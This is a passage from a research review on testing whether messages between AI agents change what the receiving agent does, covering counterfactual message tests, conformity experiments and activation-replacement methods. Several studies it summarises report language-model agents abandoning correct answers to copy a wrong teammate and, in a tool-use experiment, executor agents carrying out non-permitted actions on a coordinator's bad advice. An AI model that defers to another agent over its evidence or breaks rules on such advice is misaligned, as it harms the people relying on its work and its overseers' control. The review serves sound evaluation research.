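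The researchers also computed CIC for the normally trained agents over 1,000 test games. By their criterion, changing the message had no effect on the receiver in 89.3% of the two-action games, 97.9% of the four-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

The informative part of a reported CIC value is its excess over the floor, the value for a message with no effect. Under the published formula the floor should be 0, but the lowest value the researchers report is 1.386, which is ln 4, the natural logarithm of the number of symbols. The floors for the larger games are 1.792 and 2.303, which are ln 6 and ln 10. An offset of exactly this size would arise if the calculation gave every message equal weight and divided by that weight once too often. The two-action games had an average CIC of 1.408 and a speaker consistency of 0.202, but their CIC exceeded the floor by an average of only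 0.022 nats. That is about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the receiver in the left-and-right example. In the eight-action games the excess is zero to three decimal places.

A game counted as showing "no effect" if its CIC was less than 2% above the floor, which in the two-action games allows an excess of up to 0.04 bits. A receiver that chose one action 61% of the time after half of the symbols and 39% of the time after the others would still count as unaffected. "Little or no effect" is therefore a safer description of the result, although the tiny averages suggest that most games were well under the limit.

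### Why the messages predicted the actions

The correlation came from how the researchers built the agents. Each agent was a neural network with two shared layers that fed two outputs, one for its action and one for its message. The action output could only draw straight dividing lines through the values from the last shared layer, so an agent could choose well only if situations calling for different actions produced values that lay apart. The message output received the same values, so almost any way of turning them into symbols would tend to produce different symbols for those situations.

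The last two rows of the table support this explanation. When Lowe and colleagues never trained the message output, its random starting weights still gave a speaker consistency of 0.171 in the two-action games. When they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, the figure fell to 0.028. In the four-action games, separate networks still left a speaker consistency of 0.124, about a quarter of the normal value, so their claim that the correlation disappears completely is slightly too strong.

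This explains why the agents signaled, but not why their partners ignored signals that predicted the agents' next moves. The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from the information available to its partner. Leaving out the message hardly reduced the probes' accuracy. The partner could already infer most of the message's information from the payoff tables, which both agents could see.

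The results were similar when the agents could see the previous five rounds. Speaker consistency in the two-action games was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues expect the same false sign of communication to appear occasionally wherever the same layers produce both messages and actions, which is a common design.

### Agents that listen now and then

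Agents can learn to listen if they are rewarded for sending useful messages. Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two games about shared resources. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of harvesting. Each agent could send a symbol at every step, and earned a bonus when its symbol changed what another agent did next. The researchers measured this influence with the same divergence that CIC averages, which compares the receiver's action probabilities after the actual symbol with an average over the symbols the sender could have sent instead.

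Agents trained without the bonus showed almost no instantaneous coordination. Agents trained with the bonus did show it, but only when the researchers limited the analysis to moments of above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of all steps. The rest of the time, the receivers had no reason to change what they were doing.

A low average CIC can therefore mean that messages have little influence in every situation, or that they have more influence in only a few. If a message carries 0.53 bits of influence in one situation out of twenty and none in the others, the average is about 0.03 bits, the same as in Lowe and colleagues' two-action games. A team of coding agents could easily produce this pattern if it made nineteen routine comments for every one that stopped a bad merge. Reporting how CIC varies between situations, as Lowe and colleagues did with their share of unaffected games,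 is more informative than reporting the average alone.

### Applying the measures to text

For language-model agents, a correlation between messages and actions is just as easy to get, because the sender produces both with the same weights and from the same prompt. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language models play simple strategic games after telling each one to be cooperative or selfish. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent proposed that both choose option A and chose A itself, while the selfish agent argued for option B and chose B. Each message predicted its sender's action, but the assigned personalities could have produced the same match even if neither agent had read the other's message. The sender also has its own message in context when it acts, so it may be following through on what it wrote.

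One of Lowe and colleagues' checks cannot be applied to language-model agents. In their agents, a separate set of weights connected the incoming message to the rest of the network, and if those weights were all zero, the agent could not be affected by the message. A language model processes a message with the same weights as the rest of its prompt, so it has no message-specific weights to inspect.

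Counting also gives unreliable estimates of mutual information when nearly every message is unique. Suppose a reviewer writes 100 comments, all worded differently, and the fixer changes the code after half of them. In a table of counts, each comment appears once, next to a single outcome, so the comments seem to predict the outcome perfectly. The estimated mutual information is 1 bit, even if the fixer ignored every comment.

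Buscemi and colleagues dealt with this problem in games where each message was a list of ten numbers. They reduced each list to its most frequent number, kept the five most common results and grouped the rest together. They then shuffled the messages between runs 300 times and checked how often the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. Shuffling breaks any link between message and action but leaves the upward bias in place. As a further control, a program replaced the agents' messages with random numbers. In one-shot games, the receiver's action depended on the message in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, personalities and number format when agents wrote the numbers, and in none of 53 when the program did.

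They conclude that the receivers responded to the messages, because in a one-shot game nothing else varies between runs. But the agents wrote in turn, and each saw the full exchange before acting, so an agent's own message varied too. In one run the first agent sent the opening of the Fibonacci sequence, and the second replied by continuing it. If the first agent based its choice on its own message, that choice would correlate with the reply even if the agent ignored the reply. The random-number control does not rule this out, because the program wrote both of its messages independently. Replacing the reply while keeping the first message would show whether the reply affected the first agent's choice.

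A more basic difficulty with long messages is that they can carry more information than a researcher can verify. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a modest number of samples without making assumptions about the data. With N samples, the guaranteed bound cannot reliably exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 1,000 messages that is about 27 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly 10¹⁴ messages. This limit matters to a researcher who wants to know how much a long report reveals about everything its sender has seen. It hardly matters when the receiver has only two options, since a message can carry at most 1 bit about that choice.

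CIC avoids the problem of common causes because the researcher sets the message. But the published procedure tries every possible message, which is practical with ten symbols but not with text because there are too many possible messages. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender instead. In a code-review pipeline, a researcher could run the reviewer several times on the same patch and give each version of its comment to a fresh copy of the fixer.

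The result then depends on the sender as well as the receiver. Suppose the sender in the left-and-right example says "left" 99% of the time when the agents need to meet. The receiver still chooses A with probability 0.9 after "left" and 0.1 after "right", but CIC in that situation falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.02 because the receiver almost never gets "right". If a reviewer always makes the same comment on a given patch, CIC is zero, even if the fixer would follow any comment it received. A researcher can instead write a set of alternative messages and weight them equally. This tests how much a message could influence the receiver, but the result depends on which alternatives the researcher writes. CIC values from the two methods are not comparable.

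The receiver's probabilities can also be hard to obtain. If it chooses from a short list of answers, the researcher can read them from the model's token probabilities. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) scores answers this way, with the task and earlier conversation held fixed. If the receiver writes code, the researcher has to run it many times after each message and sort the results into categories. Small samples again bias the estimate upward. With two messages and ten runs each, a receiver that ignores both messages and picks between two actions at random scores roughly 0.04 bits on average.

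Lowe and colleagues warn against testing whether agents use messages by deleting them. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent that has always received messages may fail when the channel goes blank, even if the messages never contained anything useful. (Their own definition of positive listening compares each message with an empty one, so it is open to the same objection.) They recommend comparing agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one. Lazaridou and Baroni caution that even if the agents with a channel do better, this is weak evidence that the messages were useful, because the channel also adds network capacity, which may have helped the agents learn.

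Training a large language model from scratch to test one channel is impractical, and blanking a text message can cause other problems. If Imbue's fixer received its usual instruction with no comments after it, it might look for issues itself, and its behaviour would change because the prompt no longer made sense. Replacing the comment with one about a different patch keeps the prompt intact, although a fixer might still notice that the comment does not fit. Zhang and Emu (2026) treat these two comparisons separately when they adapt the measures to latent messages in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* A replacement should also resemble the original in length and timing. Lazaridou and Baroni cite trained agents that passed information through the number of turns they took, regardless of the symbols they sent.

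Earlier turns can confound the measure in any conversation longer than one exchange. If a reviewer and a fixer both saw a test fail in an earlier round, the reviewer may mention the failure and the fixer may repair it, but both may be reacting to the earlier round. To remove such effects, Jaques and colleagues had to hold fixed the receiver's internal memory as well as its view of the game. This is easier with a frozen language model, because a researcher who saves the full context can replay it exactly. But the replay has to stop at the message under test, because any later turns left in place will contain replies to a message that is no longer there.

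Influence is also weaker evidence of usefulness in language-model agents than in agents trained only on their own reward. The receivers in Jaques and colleagues' experiments were trained this way, so they had reason to ignore any symbol that did not help them. The most influenced agents also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game. A language model is already trained to act on the text in its prompt, so it may follow a review comment because the comment reads like an instruction, whether or not following it improves the code.

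## Testing how a text message changes what its reader does

In a listener-effect test, the researcher replaces the real message with a counterfactual one, runs the receiver again and compares the results. Nobody can try every possible text, so the researcher picks a few replacements, and the choice determines what the test measures. Suppose a reviewer writes to a fixer: "The date parser fails on leap years, so add a check." The table gives five possible replacements for this comment.

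| Counterfactual message | What the fixer reads instead | What it means if the real comment has a different effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Getting this comment matters, for whatever reason |
| Filler text | Unrelated sentences with no sender named | The comment's content or the reviewer's name matters, beyond the presence of extra text |
| Filler labelled as the partner's | The same sentences under the reviewer's name | The content matters, since the name is the same in both cases |
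| The receiver's own text labelled as the partner's | A comment the fixer wrote, under the reviewer's name | The reviewer contributed something that the fixer would not have written |
| Reversed conclusion | "The date parser handles leap years, so leave it alone." | The comment's conclusion matters, beyond its topic and style |

Comparing two replacements with each other can also help. For instance, comparing the same filler with and without the reviewer's name tests the name's effect. Zhang and Emu, who study latent messages, also substitute a real message from another example.

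Every comparison needs a baseline for chance, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, ran 192 unchanged prompts three times each, and the agent's action varied in 14 of them (7.3%).

### Messages in repeated games

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used every replacement in the table except the reversed conclusion. They first compared pairs of agents that could send messages with pairs that could not. Each pair played ten rounds of a game in which both players choose A or B at the same time. The agents ran on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families.

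Pairs of agents played four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always scores more by choosing B, but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. In Harmony, a player always scores more by choosing A. In Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on what the partner chooses. Each game came in six framings, such as a business rivalry or a friendship. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one short, non-binding sentence before every choice, without having seen its partner's. With 100 pairs for each combination, there were 19,200 pairs in total.

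Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and rose significantly in five, all of which had social or team framings.

The first figure is surprisingly high, since an agent choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents alternated, switching at every opportunity, even in Harmony, where an agent loses points every time it leaves A. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but only by 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Agents with messages also chose A more often and earned more points.

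The alternation could mean that the agents used their messages to agree on a plan, but Lorè and colleagues point out that it also fits a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer. If that tendency was the cause, almost any text before the choice might have disrupted the alternation.

### Seven versions of the same prompt

To find out what in the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues went back to 38,400 choices by agents that had exchanged messages. They kept the history of each game as it was, varied only the latest message, and read the probability of choosing A from the model's token probabilities. If this probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

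p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

This is the expected switching. On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures how far the agent's preference moves between rounds, and the other two terms measure how undecided it is in each round. An agent that chooses A with probability 0.9 and then 0.1 has an expected switching of 82%, of which 64 percentage points come from the change in preference. An agent that chooses A with probability 0.5 in both rounds has an expected switching of 50%, all from indecision.

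The filler was plain facts, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." The table shows how many percentage points each version reduced expected switching by, compared with no message. A negative number means switching became more likely.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Receiver's own text labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
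| Partner's text labelled as the receiver's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Receiver's own text labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Filler | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Filler labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The partner's real message cut Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, and Qwen's own text, presented as the partner's, cut it by 13.1 points. Qwen's own text could not have given it any information about its partner, so the drop is not evidence that Qwen learned something from the partner's message. The two messages were probably much alike, because both agents ran the same model on nearly the same prompt. The drop seems to have depended on Qwen reading a sentence about the game under its partner's name, whether or not the partner had written it.

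In Falcon, filler sentences about grass and sky had as much effect as the partner's real message. A researcher who had only tried deleting the message would have found a clear effect and might have attributed it to what the partner said.

Filler labelled with the partner's name made switching more likely in all four models, so it gives a very different baseline from plain filler. The real message cut Qwen's expected switching by 21.1 points compared with labelled filler, but by only about 5.6 points compared with plain filler. In Granite, the real message had no effect compared with silence but cut expected switching by 10.2 points compared with labelled filler, so Granite did respond to the content of its partner's messages. Some of the 21.1 points may reflect Qwen's reaction to the labelled filler itself, since it is strange for a partner who has been discussing strategy to suddenly announce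 that grass is green.

The outcome measure can also miss a message's effect. If a message lowered an agent's probability of choosing A from 90% to 10% in every round, expected switching would stay at 18%, even though the agent's behaviour had almost reversed. CIC would detect the change because it compares the action probabilities directly. The values near zero for Gemma's real messages therefore do not show that Gemma ignored them.

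Changing one message does not show the effect of a whole conversation. Lorè and colleagues found that messages cut Granite's switching by 74 points over full games, but removing only the latest message had almost no effect. The history still contained the earlier messages and the steady play that followed them.

### The partner's last move

The same message can also have opposite effects depending on what happened before it. In a second experiment, Lorè and colleagues set the partner's previous action to A or B and then gave the receiver one of two messages. The cooperative message read, "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round." The other said that the partner would prioritise its own score.

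After the partner had played A, Gemma's expected switching was 11.9 points higher with the selfish message than with the cooperative one, but after the partner had played B, it was 24.3 points lower. Granite showed the same reversal, with expected switching 19.9 points higher after A and 12.7 points lower after B. In Falcon, the wording changed expected switching by 39.8 points after A and hardly at all after B.

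In Qwen the two differences were 3.2 points and −3.6 points, which average to almost zero. A researcher who pooled the two histories would have concluded that it made no difference which message Qwen received. Pooling hid the receiver's response in the left-and-right example for the same reason. The reversals may occur because a message makes the receiver's behavior steadier when it fits the partner's last move. Lorè and colleagues do not claim this, since which words fit which action depends on the game.

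### Removing a component inside the model

In their third experiment, Lorè and colleagues intervened inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of prompts containing either the cooperative or the selfish message, and averaged them separately for each message. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, which is a pattern of change in the numbers. They then had Qwen and Falcon play new rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, and removed the component along this direction whenever an agent chose an action.

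Doing this in any of the first 18 of 28 layers did not significantly increase switching, but doing it at layers 20, 22 or 24 increased it in both models. The largest change was in Qwen at layer 22, where switching rose from 6% to 70%. Qwen still made each choice with high confidence, so it had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random.

These results come from complete games, in which each altered choice became part of the history for the next round. They show that steady play depends on something in the late layers, but it is hard to say what. Lorè and colleagues did not remove a random direction for comparison, so other damage of the same size might have had the same effect. The cooperative and selfish messages also favour different actions, so the direction may represent a preference for A. Removing that preference would disrupt an agent's play whether or not the preference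 came from a message.

### Wrong messages that replace right answers

A receiver in the games cannot reach the correct answer alone, so the games cannot show whether it follows messages it should reject. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using a common setup in which one agent drafts an answer and another reviews it.

The sender, usually GPT-4o-mini, wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The receiver got this message and enough evidence to answer the question. Four of the five benchmarks consisted of questions about passages of text, and the fifth, BIRD, required database queries. The receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. In the control condition, a neutral placeholder such as "N/A" replaced the message.

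Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable if the receiver got it right without the message in at least two of three attempts. The 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark produced 2,667 such cases, and the receiver answered wrongly after reading the message in 297 of them (11.1%). The rate ranged from 1.5% to 32% and was highest for Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

These rates include many questions where the sender was right and the receiver had no bad advice to follow, and they are higher when the sender was wrong. In one later test, Gong and colleagues used 64 HotpotQA benchmark questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer alone but the sender had got wrong. GPT-4o-mini got 17 of them wrong (27%) when it saw the message and one wrong when the message was hidden.

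Receivers that switched from a right answer to a wrong one were usually copying the sender. Gong and colleagues examined 82 such cases, and in 77 of them the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. If the messages had only distracted the receivers, their errors should have been more varied.

Messages also helped receivers with questions they could not answer alone. The help and harm nearly cancelled out, so showing the message to a receiver that had the evidence lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points. A team that looked only at this average might conclude that the messages had no effect.

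### Reversing the conclusion

To check that the receivers were responding to the messages' conclusions, Gong and colleagues had another model rewrite the messages. The model made wrong conclusions right and right conclusions wrong, and adjusted the reasoning to match. The table shows the receiver's accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

| Questions | No message | Original message | Reversed conclusion |
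|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sender wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, sender right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| MuSiQue, sender wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| MuSiQue, sender right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |

The receiver's answers moved with the conclusion in both directions. This is much better evidence that content matters than an effect of deletion would be, because the receiver gets the same kind of message in both conditions. But the rewritten messages overlapped with the originals by only 60% to 73%, so Gong and colleagues also tried a minimal edit that changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it.

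On MuSiQue, the minimal edit caused GPT-4o-mini to abandon 12 of 48 correct answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 to abandon 13 of 51. Kimi K2.6 abandoned 3 of 49, which was not statistically significant. On database queries, the three receivers together abandoned one of 113. Changing the conclusion can therefore be enough to change some receivers' answers, but the reasoning around it often matters too.

A receiver that copied the last line of every message and ignored the rest would pass the reversed-conclusion test perfectly. The test therefore shows that a receiver responds to the conclusion, but not that it has weighed the conclusion against the evidence in the message.

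There is some evidence that receivers use more than the last line of a message. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on MuSiQue, its wrong messages raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points overall. Gong and colleagues found that in 86% of the 22 questions where a wrong message had helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver had picked it out despite the wrong conclusion. But on questions the receiver could already answer, Kimi's wrong messages lowered accuracy by 22.8 points.

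### Labels, timing and second attempts

A receiver might give up a right answer for reasons unrelated to what the message says, such as deference to a teammate. Gong and colleagues tested this on the 64 HotpotQA questions by changing how they introduced the message. GPT-4o-mini went wrong on 17 questions when they attributed the message to "a teammate", 16 when they attributed it to an "unverified tool", and 18 when they gave no source. It went wrong on 16 when they told it that the evidence took precedence over the draft, so that instruction made no real difference either.

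The receiver might also have been anchored on the first answer it saw. When Gong and colleagues had it answer from the evidence before showing it the message, it still moved to the sender's wrong answer about as often. A second attempt might also be enough to unsettle a right answer, so they gave the receiver the same two-step review with and without the message. Of the HotpotQA questions the sender had got wrong, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it.

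Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, reached a similar conclusion about labels with six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read six inserted lines and answered again. The models switched away from 66.5% of their right answers when the lines only repeated a wrong answer, as in "The answer is B". They switched away from 57.4% when each line was attributed to a numbered person, and from 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts.

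Experiments on conformity usually present a wrong answer as the opinion of other agents and count every change of answer as deference to them. By Hu and Qu's measure, most of these changes would have happened even if the prompt had not mentioned other agents. In their controls, models changed 10.3% of their correct answers when asked again with no inserted text, and 19.7% after six neutral reminders. They changed 15.2% after six lines asserting an option that did not exist, so the models needed an available option to switch to.

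In nearly all of 60 written chains of thought from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, the receiver in Gong and colleagues' experiments cited relevant evidence and then gave the sender's wrong answer. One question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was the director from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek noted both facts, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency". A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the receiver had clearly processed the evidence it needed.

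### Receivers that follow too easily

In Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, the receivers mostly ignored the messages they were sent. Because those agents had learned from reward alone, a strong response to a message would have been good evidence that a receiver had learned to use the channel.

Language-model receivers usually fail in the opposite way. Their training has taught them to respond to any text in the prompt, so a researcher should expect some effect before the agents have communicated anything useful. In Hu and Qu's experiment, neutral reminders changed almost a fifth of right answers, and filler steadied Falcon as much as its partner's messages did. A non-zero effect is therefore weak evidence that a receiver has understood a message. Whether the effect shows understanding depends on which counterfactual the researcher used and on whether the receiver responds differently to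 good and bad messages.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this last point directly. The researchers have each agent answer every question alone, then pair agents that disagree and record two rates. The correction rate is how often a wrong receiver becomes right after hearing from a right sender. The preservation rate is how often a right receiver stays right after hearing from a wrong sender. A receiver that always copies the sender scores 100% on correction and 0% on preservation, and one that never changes its answer scores the reverse. Both average 50%, so only a receiver that can tell good messages from bad ones will do much better.

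The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In the first row, the receiver reconsidered its answer without receiving a message.

| Message | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Sender's answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| Sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |

The full message had a very large effect, mostly because it made the receiver follow the sender more often, whether the sender was right or wrong. The receiver became only slightly better at telling when the sender was right. Estimated accuracy over the whole benchmark was 70.3% without messages and 70.9% with full ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a worse balance when peers gave answers without reasons, with wrong peers doing much more harm than right peers did good.

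*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) describes another way to overrate messages, which is to judge their useful information by the gain from a perfect selector. For each question, the selector keeps the better of the receiver's two answers, one given with the message and one without. Much of the gain can come from luck, because any disturbance to the input turns some wrong answers into right ones, and the selector keeps only those changes. Input changes with no information about the answer, such as reordering the options, gave a median of 76% of the same gain when they altered answers as often as the messages did.

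Following a message is often sensible. On the DROP benchmark, Gong and colleagues' sender was right 82% of the time, and its messages raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 63.6% to 86.8%. On HotpotQA, the sender was right only half the time, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.2%. The HotpotQA prompt did not include any information about the sender's reliability. The receiver could have compared the draft with its evidence, but it often gave the evidence too little weight.

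This also makes it hard to fix the problem by withholding messages. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on the three benchmarks where Gong and colleagues tried it. A system that removed suspect messages would need about 66% of its alarms to be correct on database queries to do more good than harm, and about 94% on a benchmark where the sender was usually right.

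### Agents that act on advice

Agents that use tools can do damage by following a bad message, and Zhu measured how often they do. Zhu tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the main experiment, two specialists and a coordinator prepared a recommendation for a fourth agent, the executor. The executor could carry out an action directly, carry it out after checking whether it was permitted, or do nothing. Zhu saved the recommendation and gave the executor either that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. A program then applied the executor's choice to two versions of the task, one where the action was permitted and one where it was not.

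| Message to the executor | Broke the rules when the action was not permitted | Completed the task when it was permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Executors without messages broke the rules less often, but partly because they did less, so rule-breaking alone doesn't show whether communication is harmful. In a follow-up, executors followed the coordinator's advice closely. When the coordinator recommended acting directly, the executor broke the rules in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when it read a neutral message instead. When the coordinator recommended checking first, the executor broke the rules in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with the neutral message. The overall effect of messages therefore depends almost entirely on how often coordinators give bad advice.

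For the same reason, researchers cannot use Zhu's results to rank the models as receivers. In 240 cases, Sonnet 5's coordinator never recommended acting directly, so its executor had no bad advice to follow. The executor did depend on the messages, since it completed 41 percentage points more of the permitted tasks with them than with neutral text. To test whether Sonnet 5 would resist a bad recommendation, a researcher would have to give it one from another source.

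Zhu also told the executors to treat recommendations as evidence without authority. Rule-breaking fell by 9.4 percentage points, but completion of permitted tasks fell by 17.7 points. The tasks were synthetic and allowed only one action, so these results are weak evidence of how often deployed agents break rules.

### Larger models

Many of these receivers were small or several generations old, and larger models may be harder to mislead. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had models answer questions alongside seven peers. When no peer supported their answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.1% for models with 27 billion or more. But size is not a reliable guide, since the larger of the three Qwen models that Hu and Qu tested were easier to influence.

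How much a message changes its reader's answer also depends on the task. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when peers agreed on a wrong answer, 23 open-weight models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% on questions that required recalling a fact without options to choose from. A multiple-choice benchmark could therefore make receivers look more independent than they would be in open-ended work.

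Frontier models also respond to their peers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had each model fill a blank in a sentence 100 times and used its answers to write questions with two competing words. The model then chose between the words, both without seeing other answers and after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

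If the model had sometimes written the proposed word on its own, ten participants raised the word's share by 49 percentage points, and a single participant raised it by 22. If the model had never written the word but its meaning was close to the model's most common answer, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. If the meaning was far from that answer, they had no effect. A listener-effect test can therefore show anything from no effect to a 49-point shift, depending on which counterfactual the researcher picks. These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, because several words may fit a blank equally well. But they suggest that frontier models are most open to influence when a message proposes an answer close to those they already give, as a competent but mistaken colleague would.

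Messages between strong agents can also make no measurable difference. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave a messaging tool to teams built on three models of different strength. The two stronger models did no better or worse with it, and the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results, so the lead may well have read them and found nothing new. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* reports that models sometimes fail to use a message even when it contains everything they need, so over-reliance, though typical, is not the only failure.

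### Longer pipelines

Nearly all of these experiments test one hand-over from a sender to a receiver. Gong and colleagues ran a pilot with three agents in a row on 30 questions. In 7 of 16 complete runs, the last agent attributed its answer to the message it had received. This is only the agent's own account, and the sample is too small to show whether errors grow or shrink along the chain.

The arrangement of the agents probably matters a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 29,000-run experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because the correct information could reach an agent by another route. Teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy completed about 3%.

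Longer runs also make listener-effect tests harder to interpret. When a researcher changes an early message, the agents must redo every later step, and each step can turn out differently by chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that even an irrelevant early step will then seem to matter. Suppose a team fails because of a bad decision at step eight that it makes only half the time. If a researcher changes a harmless greeting at step two and reruns the rest, the team will succeed in about half of the new runs, and the greeting will appear to have caused the failure.

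*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by redoing each step many times while keeping everything before it fixed. It then identifies the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the example, redoing either step two or step eight would rescue about half of the runs, but redoing step nine would rescue none, so the method would identify step eight. Because the method tests steps one at a time, it can still mislead when two messages cause a failure only in combination.

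## Following a message inside the receiving model

Replacing a message can show that it changed the receiver's answer, but not how. The activations of later tokens (the numbers the model's layers compute for them) depend on those of earlier ones, so a message can influence the answer by many routes. Researchers who can read and overwrite the activations can test one route at a time. For example, Lorè and colleagues removed a component in the late layers during repeated games, and steady play broke down. Activation replacement instead puts the effect of a message into a receiver that has not read it.

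### Three runs of the same receiver

In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues run the receiver three times, with the task and the earlier conversation held fixed:

1. In the original-message run, the receiver reads the sender's message. The researchers record its activations at certain layers and tokens, along with the probability it gives each candidate answer.
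2. In the reference run, they delete the message or shuffle its tokens, and record the probabilities again.
3. In the replacement run, the input is the same as in the reference run, but they overwrite the activations at those layers and tokens with the ones from the first run.

The tokens, such as the words just before the answer, come after the message and are the same in every run. If the third run gives the same answer as the first, these activations were enough to reproduce the message's effect.

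To measure a partial effect, the researchers take the log probability of one answer minus that of another. Suppose this gap is −2 in the reference run, 1 with the message and 0.4 with the replaced activations. The message moved the gap by 3 and the replacement moved it by 2.4, so 80% of the effect returned. The recovery ratio does the same calculation with averages over many tasks:

ρ = average effect of the replacement / average effect of the message

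A ratio of averages can hide failures on individual tasks. Meng and colleagues give an example with two tasks, where a positive gap means that the receiver picks the first answer:

| | Reference run | Original message | Replaced activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Task 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The message moves the gap by 1 on one task and 3 on the other, while the replacement moves it by 3 and 1. Both average 2, so the recovery ratio is a perfect 1, but the replacement leads to the wrong answer on both tasks. The researchers therefore also count how often the replacement reproduces the change when the message changed the receiver's answer.

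### Nearly all of the effect, or very little

This test used 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The receiver had to choose between two answers. The control was the change in activations caused by a different message about the same question, scaled to the same size. The table shows the share of answer changes that each replacement reproduced.

| Receiver | Activations from the same message | Activations from another message |
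|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 55.1% |

Disturbing the receiver by the right amount is not enough to reproduce the effect. The control still scores fairly high, probably because there are only two answers and two messages about the same question often favour the same answer. Its results also vary a lot between the three random seeds, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points.

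Counting only changed answers matters here because just 6.9% of messages changed Qwen's answer. A replacement with no effect would agree with the original-message run about 93% of the time, and the control agreed 94% of the time. The table's percentages for Qwen are therefore based on roughly a hundred changed answers.

A high score explains less when the researchers restore more of the model's activations. Meng and colleagues prove that restoring one layer's activations for every token of the message and every token after it gives complete recovery. The remaining layers then receive the same numbers as in the original run, so they must produce the same answer, and a score of 100% would not show how the message works.

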